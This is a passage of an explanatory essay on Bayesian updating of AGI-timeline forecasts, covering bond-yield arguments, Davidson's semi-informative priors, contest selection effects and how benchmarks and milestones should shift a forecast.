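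In the most ambitious account, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for that statement, and a slow process keeps proving theorems. They call the reasoner a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can calculate reasonably quickly can earn unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. This requirement is weaker than coherence, which rules out every sure profit, including those that nobody has time to find.

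"Logical Induction" gives an algorithm that meets this standard and proves that it has several sensible properties. If the digits of π follow no pattern that can be found quickly, the algorithm learns to give about a 10% chance that a distant digit is a 7. It also obeys a version of the rule against predictable average changes, so in the long run its probability for a statement approximately equals its expected probability after more computation. The rule therefore seems to apply to arguments as well as observations.

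But these results hold only in the long run, which may be very long, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. The results also cover only uncertainty about logic, whereas a forecast of AGI also involves facts about the world. Garrabrant and colleagues begin by asking how much a famous result about the gaps between prime numbers should raise confidence in a related conjecture. Their theory doesn't give a mathematician a usable number for that, or tell a contest judge how far to move a forecast.

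A judge can still treat an argument as a kind of observation, such as "I studied this essay for a month and found no serious mistake." The Bayes factor is then the chance of that observation if the conclusion is right, divided by its chance if the conclusion is wrong. Both chances are guesses, but to estimate the second, the judge has to consider how often arguments that look good turn out to be mistaken.

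### Arguments that share a premise

Multiplying Bayes factors is correct only if each factor takes account of the evidence already counted. Suppose two essays argue that AGI will arrive by 2043 because AI will soon automate AI research. A judge who puts the probability of AGI by 2043 at 20% thinks this premise has a 75% chance of being true if AGI arrives by then and a 25% chance if it doesn't. She also thinks an essay defending the premise has an 80% chance of seeming convincing if the premise is true and a 20% chance if it is false.

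One convincing essay then has a Bayes factor of 0.65/0.35, or 1.9, and raises her estimate to 32%. It also makes her more confident in the premise, so a second essay should move her less. The correct factor for both together is 0.49/0.19, or 2.6, which raises her estimate to only 39%. If she mistakenly applied the factor of 1.9 twice, she would reach 46%, enough to earn someone a $500,000 prize under the Future Fund's rules. However many such essays she reads, her estimate can't exceed 43%, which is what it would be if she were certain of the premise.

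A new argument can also overlap with what the judge already believes. Beckstead noted that he relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's reports for his own figures. An essay that restated one of those reports more vividly would have given him little reason to change his 20%, which already took the report's argument into account. A critic who found a mistake in a report could have changed his estimate much more, because several of his reasons might have depended on the mistaken claim.

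### The best of 135 essays

Suppose all 135 essays in Open Philanthropy's contest had argued for the same wrong conclusion, and each independently had a 5% chance of seeming as persuasive as a typical winner. The chance that at least one would seem that persuasive is 1 − 0.95¹³⁵, or 99.9%. On average about seven would, compared with the contest's six actual winners.

A contest of this size would almost certainly produce some persuasive essays whatever the truth was, so their existence is hardly evidence, though the winners may still be right. If an essay has a 20% chance of seeming this good when its conclusion is correct and a 5% chance when it is wrong, a judge who picks one at random and finds it persuasive has evidence with a factor of 4. The factor falls to almost exactly 1 if the judge hears only that the best of 135 is persuasive.

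The real essays argued for many different conclusions, and their authors had often read the same things. If the 135 essays were equivalent to only ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one would be persuasive would be 40% if the conclusion were wrong and 89% if it were correct. The factor would then be 2.2, still well below 4.

Careful checking reduces the problem. A valid proof remains valid however many failed attempts its author threw away, so selection matters only for the parts of an argument that a reader can't fully check. If a month of scrutiny cut the chance that a wrong essay still seemed persuasive from 5% to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 135 wrong essays seemed persuasive would fall to 13%. Essays about AGI usually contain some steps that readers can check, such as arithmetic, and some that they can't, such as a guess about how hard robotics will be.

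Other filters operate before a judge reads anything. Beckstead said that the Future Fund didn't plan to read every entry in full. A large prize would probably go to an argument that had drawn a lot of favorable attention or been pointed out by people the fund trusted. This favors arguments that appeal to the fund's circle. The fund also asked people not to publish concrete proposals for building AGI, in case they were dangerous, though entrants could submit sensitive work privately. Anyone who read only the public entries might therefore have missed some of the best evidence for early AGI.

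A prize is also weaker evidence that an entry is right than it looks because, as Schukraft explains, the judges sometimes liked one for arguing crisply for a conclusion they rejected. The essay on bond markets, which won first prize, still has to be judged on its reasoning.

### People who have heard the same arguments

Sometimes the new evidence is only that other people disagree. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report thought a catastrophe much less likely than he did. He said he had moved somewhat towards their view, but not far, and gave several reasons.

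The first was that their written arguments hadn't persuaded him. This would settle the matter if the reviews contained everything the forecasters knew. But he acknowledged that much of forecasting may consist of deciding how much weight to give familiar considerations, which is hard to put into writing and may be where good forecasters have their greatest advantage.

He also doubted how far to trust the superforecasters' bare numbers on questions decades away, where they have less of a track record. Their poor results on AI in the 2022 tournament support that doubt, but don't show that the other side has a good record.

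His third reason was that he had already allowed for the disagreement. He knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did, so finding another group of them was no great surprise and, by the rule about expected changes, should move him only a little. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2043 a 20% chance and is about to learn a respected panel's estimate. She would go to 30% if it were higher than hers. If she was 80% sure that it would be lower, learning that it is lower should take her only to 17.5%. If she had thought the two results equally likely, the same news should take her to 10%.

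The same rule means she can't ignore the panel altogether. Carlsmith conceded that the superforecasters' lower numbers had to make him less confident if higher ones would have made him more so. Their estimates, together with the views of markets and academic economists, left him somewhat more skeptical of his own reasoning.

Finally, he saw no strong reason to defer on the last of his six premises, that the loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe, because he considered it largely a question of ethics. Similarly, if two forecasters disagree only about whether the definition of AGI requires being able to fix a pipe, they have no reason to move towards each other's probabilities.

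It also matters whether the other side has considered the same arguments. A superforecaster from the 2022 tournament wrote that most of the others hadn't engaged with the case for AI risk in any depth, and that their own group had hardly argued. Beckstead said that even a small group of technical experts who reached very different conclusions could persuade him, ideally if they were comfortable with probabilities and clearly explained the errors in the best arguments he had cited. Such an explanation is more useful than a number because the recipient can check it.

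If two equally skilled forecasters have the same evidence but estimate 20% and 45%, and neither can explain the other's mistake, they could meet at the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 31%. To stay at 20%, the first forecaster needs a better reason to trust their own judgment than that 45% seems too high.

Forecasters who revise their estimates should also publish their earlier ones. If ten people read Beckstead's 20% estimate and each moves halfway towards it, the average of their new estimates gives Beckstead's opinion as much weight as all ten of their original opinions combined.

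## Should bond prices lower a forecast of AGI by 2043?

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), which shared first prize in Open Philanthropy's contest, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use long-term interest rates to test forecasts of early AGI, since anyone who lends money for 30 years is implicitly judging what it will be worth when it is repaid. They argue that these rates would be high if investors expected AGI soon, and point out that rates were low. The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) is roughly the claim that prices already reflect all public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market consistently. Low rates are therefore a reason to expect AGI later, unless the hypothesis is false, in which case investors are making an enormous mistake that somebody could profit from.

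The essay contains no news about AI, and the interest rates were already public. Its readers learned of a connection between AI and interest rates, which is an example of learning from old evidence, as Garber described it.

### Why expecting AGI should raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns on top of inflation. People who expect to be ten times richer in 2040 have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If enough investors think either way, they put less money aside, and borrowers have to offer higher rates to get it. Economists summarize this in the Ramsey rule:

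r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate over some period and g is the yearly growth rate. The term ρ measures impatience, including the chance of dying before spending the money, and σ measures how strongly people want to even out consumption over time. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 2% then gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. Growth of 30% a year, their benchmark for "transformative" AI, gives 31%. In the data they examined, real rates had never gone above 5%.

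These figures assume that everyone is certain of the growth. To allow for doubt, the authors built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, humanity has a 15% chance of going extinct, and otherwise growth jumps from 1.8% to 30%.

| Probability of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
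| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

In this model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds only about one percentage point to the real interest rate. That chance corresponds to roughly a 30% chance within the 30-year life of a bond. If transformative AI comes, the lender will be either very rich or dead, so the repayment will be worth almost nothing to them. The lender therefore values the bond at about 70% of its usual price, and spreading that loss over 30 years adds about 1.2 points a year. The rate depends little on which outcome the lender expects. In the 45% case, moving the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raises the model's real rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

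### The evidence from past rates

The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, which guaranteed its buyers a loss of purchasing power. Even with no prospect of transformative AI, the model gives 2.8%, which is too high. The paper attributes this to the model's simplicity and relies on the differences between the model's results, not their level.

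They also checked whether high real rates have preceded fast growth. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, they found that higher rates were followed by higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Ordinary interest rates in 39 countries since 1954 showed a similar pattern. They conceded that their periods overlap and that the four countries' economies move together, so the data contain far fewer independent cases than appear in the graphs.

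Their more careful academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), compares changes in professional forecasters' long-term growth expectations with changes in real rates. It also uses inflation forecasts from 89 countries and bursts of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. This evidence supports a link between expected growth and real rates, but none of it includes growth near 30%.

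There is less evidence about the risk of extinction. Almost no research appears to exist on how it affects interest rates, so the argument relies on studies of individuals facing early death. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

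Even if the theory is right, nobody could have picked out an effect of 1.1 points in the rates of 2022. The 30-year real rate rose by two points that year, and the authors thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks were much more likely causes than AI. The rates are strong evidence that investors didn't see a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032, but only weak evidence that they gave it less than a 20% chance by 2043.

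### From low rates to a Bayes factor

Suppose low rates were certain if AGI isn't coming by 2043. If it is coming, let q be the probability that investors would have foreseen it and pushed rates up. In that case, low rates had a probability of 1 − q, so the Bayes factor is 1 − q.

| Credence in AGI by 2043 before considering rates | After, if q is 10% | After, if q is 50% | After, if q is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
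| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 45% | 42% | 29% | 8% |

The essay would have had to persuade Beckstead that q was at least 56% to lower his forecast from 20% to 10% and win $500,000 from the Future Fund. People who accept every equation so far can still disagree about whether q is that high.

If AGI is coming by 2043, investors would have pushed interest rates up only if three things were true. AGI would have to bring explosive growth or extinction before the bonds matured, the evidence available in 2022 would have to point clearly to that outcome, and investors would have to have acted on that evidence. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, gets a 12.5% probability (q) that rates would have risen, and so lowers a 20% forecast of AGI by 2043 to 18% when they haven't.

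The efficient market hypothesis supports only the last of the three. Efficient prices reflect what people could know at the time, so if the public evidence in 2022 justified a 20% credence in AGI, a perfectly efficient market would have priced in 20% even if AGI was on its way. The low rates are therefore best treated as the opinion of a large group of forecasters with money at stake, and how much weight that opinion deserves depends on how well they had studied the question.

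### Had investors studied the question?

One commenter on the essay thought traders hadn't considered how AGI would affect interest rates, and doubted that a search of trading firms' internal messages would turn up any discussion of it. Share prices predict companies' success because thousands of people analyze companies, and those who do it well get more money to trade with, but a price can't reflect knowledge that no trader has. Another reader guessed that a fair number of investors had a view of AI over the next five or ten years, but that hardly any tried to look 30 years ahead.

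Defenders of the essay replied that investors have a huge incentive to search for important probabilities they have overlooked. Chow and colleagues estimate that $1 trillion is at stake in American government bonds alone. A three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of the $17 trillion in privately held bonds by about 12%, or $2 trillion, with roughly half of that loss falling on bonds maturing in more than ten years.

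They also give examples of investors who seemed to know more than the public. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian worked out from a 461% rise in the shares of lithium producers that the new hydrogen bomb contained lithium. That case differs from AGI because some people already knew what was in the bomb, whereas nobody in 2022 knew when AGI would arrive. The authors themselves call for tests of how well markets forecast over long periods.

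### Can anyone profit from being right?

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* objects that investors have no incentive to correct a price if they can't profit from doing so. A bet on early AGI ties up an investor's money until AGI makes it nearly worthless. A shrewd investor who expects AGI soon would just spend more, and no individual can spend enough to move interest rates. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the essay, adds that no analyst is paid to find out whether the world has a 1% or a 10% chance of ending so that clients can decide how much to save.

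The essay's answer is that investors can profit before AGI arrives by borrowing long-term bonds, selling them, and buying them back for less once other people expect AGI and rates rise. A three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the price of a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by about 60%. This plan fails if AI takes over so suddenly that other investors have no time to change their minds. Even then, somebody who thinks rates are too low can borrow now and spend the money, as the essay suggests philanthropists should.

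This answers the claim that nobody can profit, but profiting is still hard. The trader has to guess when other investors will change their minds, and may lose money for ten years before they do. A reader who knew the trading firm Jane Street said that it doesn't make bets of this length on interest rates. These obstacles lower q but don't reduce it to zero.

### What if most people don't get richer?

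The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one person who gets richer. If AGI enriches only a small elite, everybody else still has a reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept that this would dampen the effect on interest rates but think critics overrate it. They argue that the wealthy influence asset prices most, so their reluctance to save would outweigh other people's saving, and that growth of 30% could hardly happen without benefits throughout the economy.

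Caleb Maresca of New York University has since built a model in which rates fall instead. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate drops to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) explains that this can happen because AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few shares and expect their wages to lose value, so they save more, which lowers the safe rate. But Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that households competing for wealth before AI arrives could raise one-year rates to between 10% and 16%. Whether rates rise or fall therefore depends on assumptions about who will own what.

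Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect of growth on interest rates also depends on the kind of growth. If growth mostly brings new products, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may want money in 2045 as much as they do now, however rich they are by then. Andrews and Farboodi list models with a growing variety of goods among those in which faster growth needn't raise rates.

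### Yields around the release of new models

Andrews and Farboodi also tested how bond investors respond to AI news. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and compared the movements in American government bond yields around them with those around thousands of sets of random dates. (A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price, so it falls when the price rises.)

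Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The other 13 had no clear effect. The essay's theory predicts that yields would rise, not fall, when people expect general AI sooner.

The finding is only suggestive. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, it is statistically significant for a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release (p = 0.04) but not for 30 (p = 0.13). Daniel Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields rose by about 0.1 points around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download. When he included these releases, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

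If the simple theory were right, the average release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 or 2.9 points. It is hard to believe that investors drew either conclusion during three years of rapid progress. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that rich shareholders save most of their gains from AI. Another is that faster growth would make government debt safer, but the price of insurance against an American default barely moved.

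These results weaken the objection that bond investors ignore AI. They also weaken the essay's conclusion, because if good news about AI lowers yields, low yields aren't evidence against AGI.

### Why have real yields risen since?

| Date | American 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | −0.44% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% |
| December 15, 2025 | 2.61% |
| June 11, 2026 | 2.72% |
| August 20, 2026 | 2.97% |

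The figures for 2021 and June 2026 come from Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate*, and the December 2025 figure comes from an earlier reading on Multpl. The last figure is the result of a government auction and was the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

The yield has risen by about 1.4 points since the essay's cutoff at the end of 2022. In the essay's model, it would rise by that much if investors went from ignoring transformative AI to giving it roughly a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2043. Long inflation-linked bonds have lost about a quarter of their value since the cutoff, so a bet on higher rates would have paid off, but it could have done so for reasons unrelated to AGI.

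Expected inflation explains little of the rise in long-term bond yields since the end of 2023. DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* calculates that the ordinary 30-year yield has risen by 1.14 percentage points in that time and the real yield, which excludes expected inflation, by 1.07. Heavy borrowing is a more likely cause. 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026) ("AI infrastructure bonds, a 'money-sucking black hole', push up real yields") reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The American government's deficit for the year is about $1.9 trillion, almost nine times that $220 billion. Real yields in Britain and Germany are also near their highest in more than a decade, and one fund manager quoted in the article thinks defense, energy security and infrastructure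 matter more in Europe than spending on AI.

In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin thought that borrowing for data centers was probably already raising interest rates. This differs from the mechanism in the essay, where rates rise because people save less. A company that borrows to build a data center competes for savings, and it only needs to expect that AI will be profitable. Sarma and colleagues treat such investment as informed bets by people risking their own money, which makes it some evidence for faster progress. But a data center can pay for itself even if AI never does most human work.

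Of the explanations for the rise in yields, expectations of AGI have the least direct support. Through 2025, yields tended to fall when the leading companies released better models, but they should have risen if expectations of AGI were driving them up. Halperin thought inflation and central banks probably explained most of the rise since the pandemic. He considered the real yield of 2.75% at the time high but within historical norms, and far below what investors would demand if they expected growth of 30%. He added that growth of 5% would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates.

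For a forecaster who gives AGI by 2043 a 20% chance, a real yield near 3% is therefore weak evidence in either direction. If she thinks such a yield is 30% likely if AGI arrives by 2043 and 25% likely if it doesn't, she should raise her forecast to 23%. If she thinks investors who saw AGI coming would have pushed yields much higher, she might swap the two figures and lower her forecast to 17%. The yield is much harder to reconcile with a 50% chance of explosive growth within ten years, because in the essay's model yields would be more than six percentage points higher if investors agreed with that forecast.

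## How should the number change as time passes and AI advances?

A forecaster who learned nothing about AI except that AGI hadn't arrived should slightly lower their probability of AGI by 2043 every year. Anyone who follows AI also sees new results, some of which are reasons to raise the probability. Working out these two effects separately makes the overall change easier to judge.

### Deadlines and moving horizons

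Beckstead used both "by 2043" and "within 20 years", which meant the same thing at the start of 2023. At the end of 2026, "within 20 years" means by the end of 2046.

Suppose a forecaster has said "20% within 20 years" every year since 2023, because she thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in any year. That chance is about 1.1%, which gives 16% over the 16 years left before 2043. Her probability of AGI by 2043 has therefore fallen from 20% to 16% without any change in her view, though someone comparing the two figures might report that she has become more skeptical. A colleague who has kept his probability for 2043 at 20% looks steadier, but he must have raised his yearly chance from 1.1% to 1.4%.

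The safest fix is to convert every horizon into a date. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance within 20 years, that is, by 2036. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* estimates the probability of AGI by the same date so that readers can compare the two figures.

### After years without AGI

Let F be the forecaster's cumulative distribution. If AGI hasn't arrived and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the probability that it arrives by a deadline is

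(F(deadline) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now)).

The numerator is the original probability that AGI would arrive between now and the deadline, and the denominator is the original probability that it would not have arrived by now.

On the curve reconstructed earlier from Beckstead's description, the probability per year falls in a straight line from 1.04 percentage points in 2023 to half that in 2100. After t years, the cumulative probability in percent is

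F(t) = 1.039t − 0.00337t².

This gives a 19.4% probability of AGI by 2043 and a 4.1% probability by the end of 2026. Since AGI didn't arrive in those four years, the probability for 2043 falls to (19.4 − 4.1) / (100 − 4.1), or 16%.

| No AGI by the start of | AGI by 2043 | AGI by 2070 | AGI within the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19% | 41% | 19% |
| 2027 | 16% | 39% | 20% |
| 2031 | 12% | 36% | 20% |
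| 2035 | 8% | 33% | 20% |
| 2040 | 3% | 30% | 21% |

The last column hardly changes. Someone with this curve could say "about 20% within 20 years" in 2023 and again in 2040, while their figure for 2043 fell from 19% to 3%. (These are consequences of what Beckstead wrote in 2022, and he may think something quite different now.)

The 2043 figure falls faster the more of its probability the forecaster had placed in years that have since passed without AGI. A forecaster who gave AGI a 20% chance by 2043 but only 1% by the end of 2026 should now be at 19%. One who gave it 20% by 2043 and 10% by the end of 2026 should be at 11%.

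On Beckstead's curve, the four years without AGI since 2023 are weak evidence against its arrival by 2043. The chance of seeing no AGI by now was 79% if it arrives by 2043 and 100% if it doesn't, so the Bayes factor is 0.79.

### Estimating from the length of past effort

Beckstead partly relied on Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that is widely regarded as the start of AI research. This person has since heard only how much effort has gone into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asked how likely this person should think AGI is by 2036. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human cost, so they don't have to do physical work.

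The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a classic answer when he asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has always risen before. His rule gives an event that has failed to happen n times in a row a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next try. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives it a 1 in 66 chance in the next year and about a 20% chance in the 16 years to 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

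Davidson replaced Laplace's 50% with a first-year chance of 1/m. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(m + n). The chance of failing for another k years is

(m + n − 1)/(m + n) × (m + n)/(m + n + 1) × … × (m + n + k − 2)/(m + n + k − 1).

Nearly everything cancels, which leaves (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1). The chance of success within k years is therefore

k / (m + n + k − 1).

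With Davidson's preferred m of 300, 64 failed years and 16 to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%. At the end of 2026, with 70 failed years and 16 to go, the chance of AGI by 2043 is 16/385, which also rounds to 4.2%.

Seventy years of failure to build AGI have lowered the yearly chance of success only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, so Davidson concludes that this failure can't justify a very low forecast. Someone who gives 1% must have other reasons, such as believing from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

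He raised his estimate from 4% to 8% by also measuring effort in two other ways. Counting each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as one attempt gave 8%, because he estimated that the field was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. Counting each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system gave 15%. He initially gave each of the three measures a weight of 30% and assigned the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had made AGI by 2020 most likely. The result was about 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%.

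People who average several models often don't shift the weights, which makes their probabilities inconsistent. Davidson gives the example of a button that, with equal probability, either makes a sound half the time or never does. The chance that three presses are all silent must be more than 50%. But someone who still thinks the two cases are equally likely after each silent press gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, and so calculates the chance of three silent presses as 0.75³, or 42%.

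### Objections to Davidson's inputs

The result depends most on m, and Davidson calls his arguments for it fairly weak. He looked at 11 major scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years, and at famous mathematical conjectures, which each have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society. He picked these comparisons partly because he could quantify them. Reviewers suggested others, including the old ambitions of immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold, which would presumably make m much larger.

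A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, objected that AI research had no clear "first trial" and that assigning one a probability makes no sense. Davidson answers a similar objection by saying that the trials needn't be real. He uses them to generate a curve for the total effort AGI will take, and he expects other reasonable curves to change the answer by less than a factor of two. This is a good defense of the formula, but it doesn't help anyone choose between an m of 100 and an m of 1,000.

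The starting year is also debatable. Brain-scale computing power first became affordable around 2000, so earlier failures may mean little. But people have tried to automate their work for thousands of years.

| Starting year | AGI by 2036 if m = 100 | If m = 300 | If m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
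| 5000 BC, years weighted by technological progress | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |

Davidson argues that a year in ancient Egypt should count for less than a year in the 20th century. When he weights years by technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 modern years, and the starting date matters much less than m.

His formula also makes AGI more likely in the first year of research than in any later year, which can't be right if AGI requires many separate achievements. When he tested versions with up to 100 independent requirements, keeping the chance of success within the first century the same, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%. It rose because the requirements make success less likely in the early decades, so more of the probability falls in later years.

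The method deliberately ignores how good AI is. Davidson noted that this made his near-term figures too high in 2020, when AGI was clearly not about to arrive. He calculated that his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025. It hadn't, so the 8% is out of date even by his own method. But in late 2026, ignoring AI's abilities probably makes the estimate too low. It is best used as a starting point and adjusted for what AI has achieved.

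### What is a milestone worth?

On Beckstead's curve, the probability of AGI by 2043 is 16%, which is odds of 0.19. Reaching a milestone that was eight times more probable if AGI comes by 2043 than if it doesn't would raise the odds to 1.52 and the probability to 60%.

Going from 16% to 60% multiplies the odds of AGI by about eight, which is a strong claim. When a milestone is reached, a forecaster's new probability of AGI can't be higher than the old one divided by the probability they had given the milestone. A forecaster can therefore go from 16% to 60% only if they had given the milestone at most a 27% chance, since 0.16/0.27 is about 0.6.

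The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 passes this check easily. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. If an expert held that view and also gave AGI by 2043 a 16% chance, the 10% would be a weighted average of two probabilities, one for futures with AGI by 2043 and one for futures without it. Many pairs of probabilities produce that average.

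| Chance of the proof if AGI comes by 2043 | Chance if it doesn't | Bayes factor | AGI by 2043 after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 9.8% | 1.1 | 18% |
| 20% | 8.1% | 2.5 | 32% |
| 38% | 4.7% | 8 | 60% |

Experts in all three rows were equally surprised by the proof, but their probabilities of AGI should now be 18%, 32% and 60%. The first row suits an expert who worried mainly about robots and factories, and the other two suit one who mainly doubted that AI could reason creatively. The last row is hard to defend if the definition of AGI includes physical work.

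Forecasters should revise their probabilities less for progress they expected than for progress that surprised them. The panel's median expert had predicted that METR's measure for 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and it had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by May. Someone with that forecast gave better than even odds to AI passing 3 hours and 6 minutes by the end of December, so learning only that it did can't raise their probability from 16% to more than 32%, and should probably leave it below 20%. A larger rise would have to be based on how early AI passed that mark, which was more than seven months before the end of the year.

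### Five benchmarks, one trend

AI companies usually report many test scores at once, and forecasters shouldn't treat each score as fully independent evidence. Epoch AI points out that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 forecasting survey are correlated, perhaps because they all depend on the same underlying ability.

Suppose this ability is improving either fast or slowly. A forecaster thinks fast improvement is 60% likely if AGI comes by 2043 and 30% likely if it doesn't. Each benchmark has a 90% chance of a high score if improvement is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. One high score then has a Bayes factor of 0.62/0.41, or 1.5. Multiplying five of these gives 7.9, which would take the forecaster from 16% to 60%. But the correct factor for all five together is

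(0.6 × 0.9⁵ + 0.4 × 0.2⁵) / (0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.2⁵) = 2.0,

which takes the forecaster to only 28%. Even 50 high scores couldn't do better, because they can only establish that improvement is fast, and that is worth a factor of two.

*My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, avoids this mistake by citing METR's graph and several related benchmarks as support for one exponential trend. Evidence that could be misleading for different reasons adds more. For example, a forecaster would learn more from a robot that can do an electrician's job than from another coding test.

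### What would count against AGI by 2043?

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, someone with Beckstead's curve would lower their probability of AGI by 2043 from 16% to 12%. Someone who now gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and an 80% chance by 2043 should make a larger cut, to 60%, because 30 of their remaining 50 percentage points fall between the end of 2030 and 2043.

Other observations could count for more, especially if forecasters say in advance how they would respond. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) developed a method for this, though it applied the method to the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers asked 24 experts and superforecasters for events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change their estimates of that risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how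 likely each event was and what their estimate of the risk would be if it did or didn't happen. A question scored well if its answer was likely to change their estimates a lot.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting sites. A question about revenue from deep learning scored 12 times as high as a popular one about machines matching human intelligence. With eight people making quick guesses about tiny probabilities, these ratios are rough, but forecasters could easily apply the method to AGI by 2043. Several things that they could check by 2030 would be evidence against it:

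- **Revenue falls.** This would suggest that AI is less useful than customers had hoped, although a price war could have the same effect.
- **Computing power stops growing.** Beckstead listed stagnating hardware among the reasons AGI might not come until after 2100. In Davidson's models based on computing power, the average forecast for 2036 is 20% if spending on the largest training run reaches $100 billion by then, but 11% if it reaches only $100 million.
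- **AI does most of the work in AI research, but progress doesn't speed up.** This would weaken the argument that automated research will quickly remove the remaining obstacles.
- **Robots still can't do ordinary jobs in unfamiliar buildings.** This matters only for definitions that include physical work.

Suppose a forecaster with Beckstead's curve decides now what would count as a stall by the end of 2030, for example that revenue has fallen and METR's measure has less than doubled in four years. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, her curve gives a 12% chance that it will by 2043. She thinks a stall is 5% likely if AGI will arrive by 2043 and 25% likely if it won't. A stall should therefore lower her forecast to 3%, and no stall should raise it to 15%, slightly below today's 16%. She already expects AI to keep improving, so four more years of progress should raise her forecast above 16% only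 if the progress is faster than she expected.

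## How have experts revised their numbers in practice?

Events have moved forecasters much more than months of paid debate, which have barely moved those on either side of the argument about AI. In November 2026, a report about one company led several prominent forecasters, within a week, to bring their dates forward by a year or more.

### Debate in the 2022 tournament

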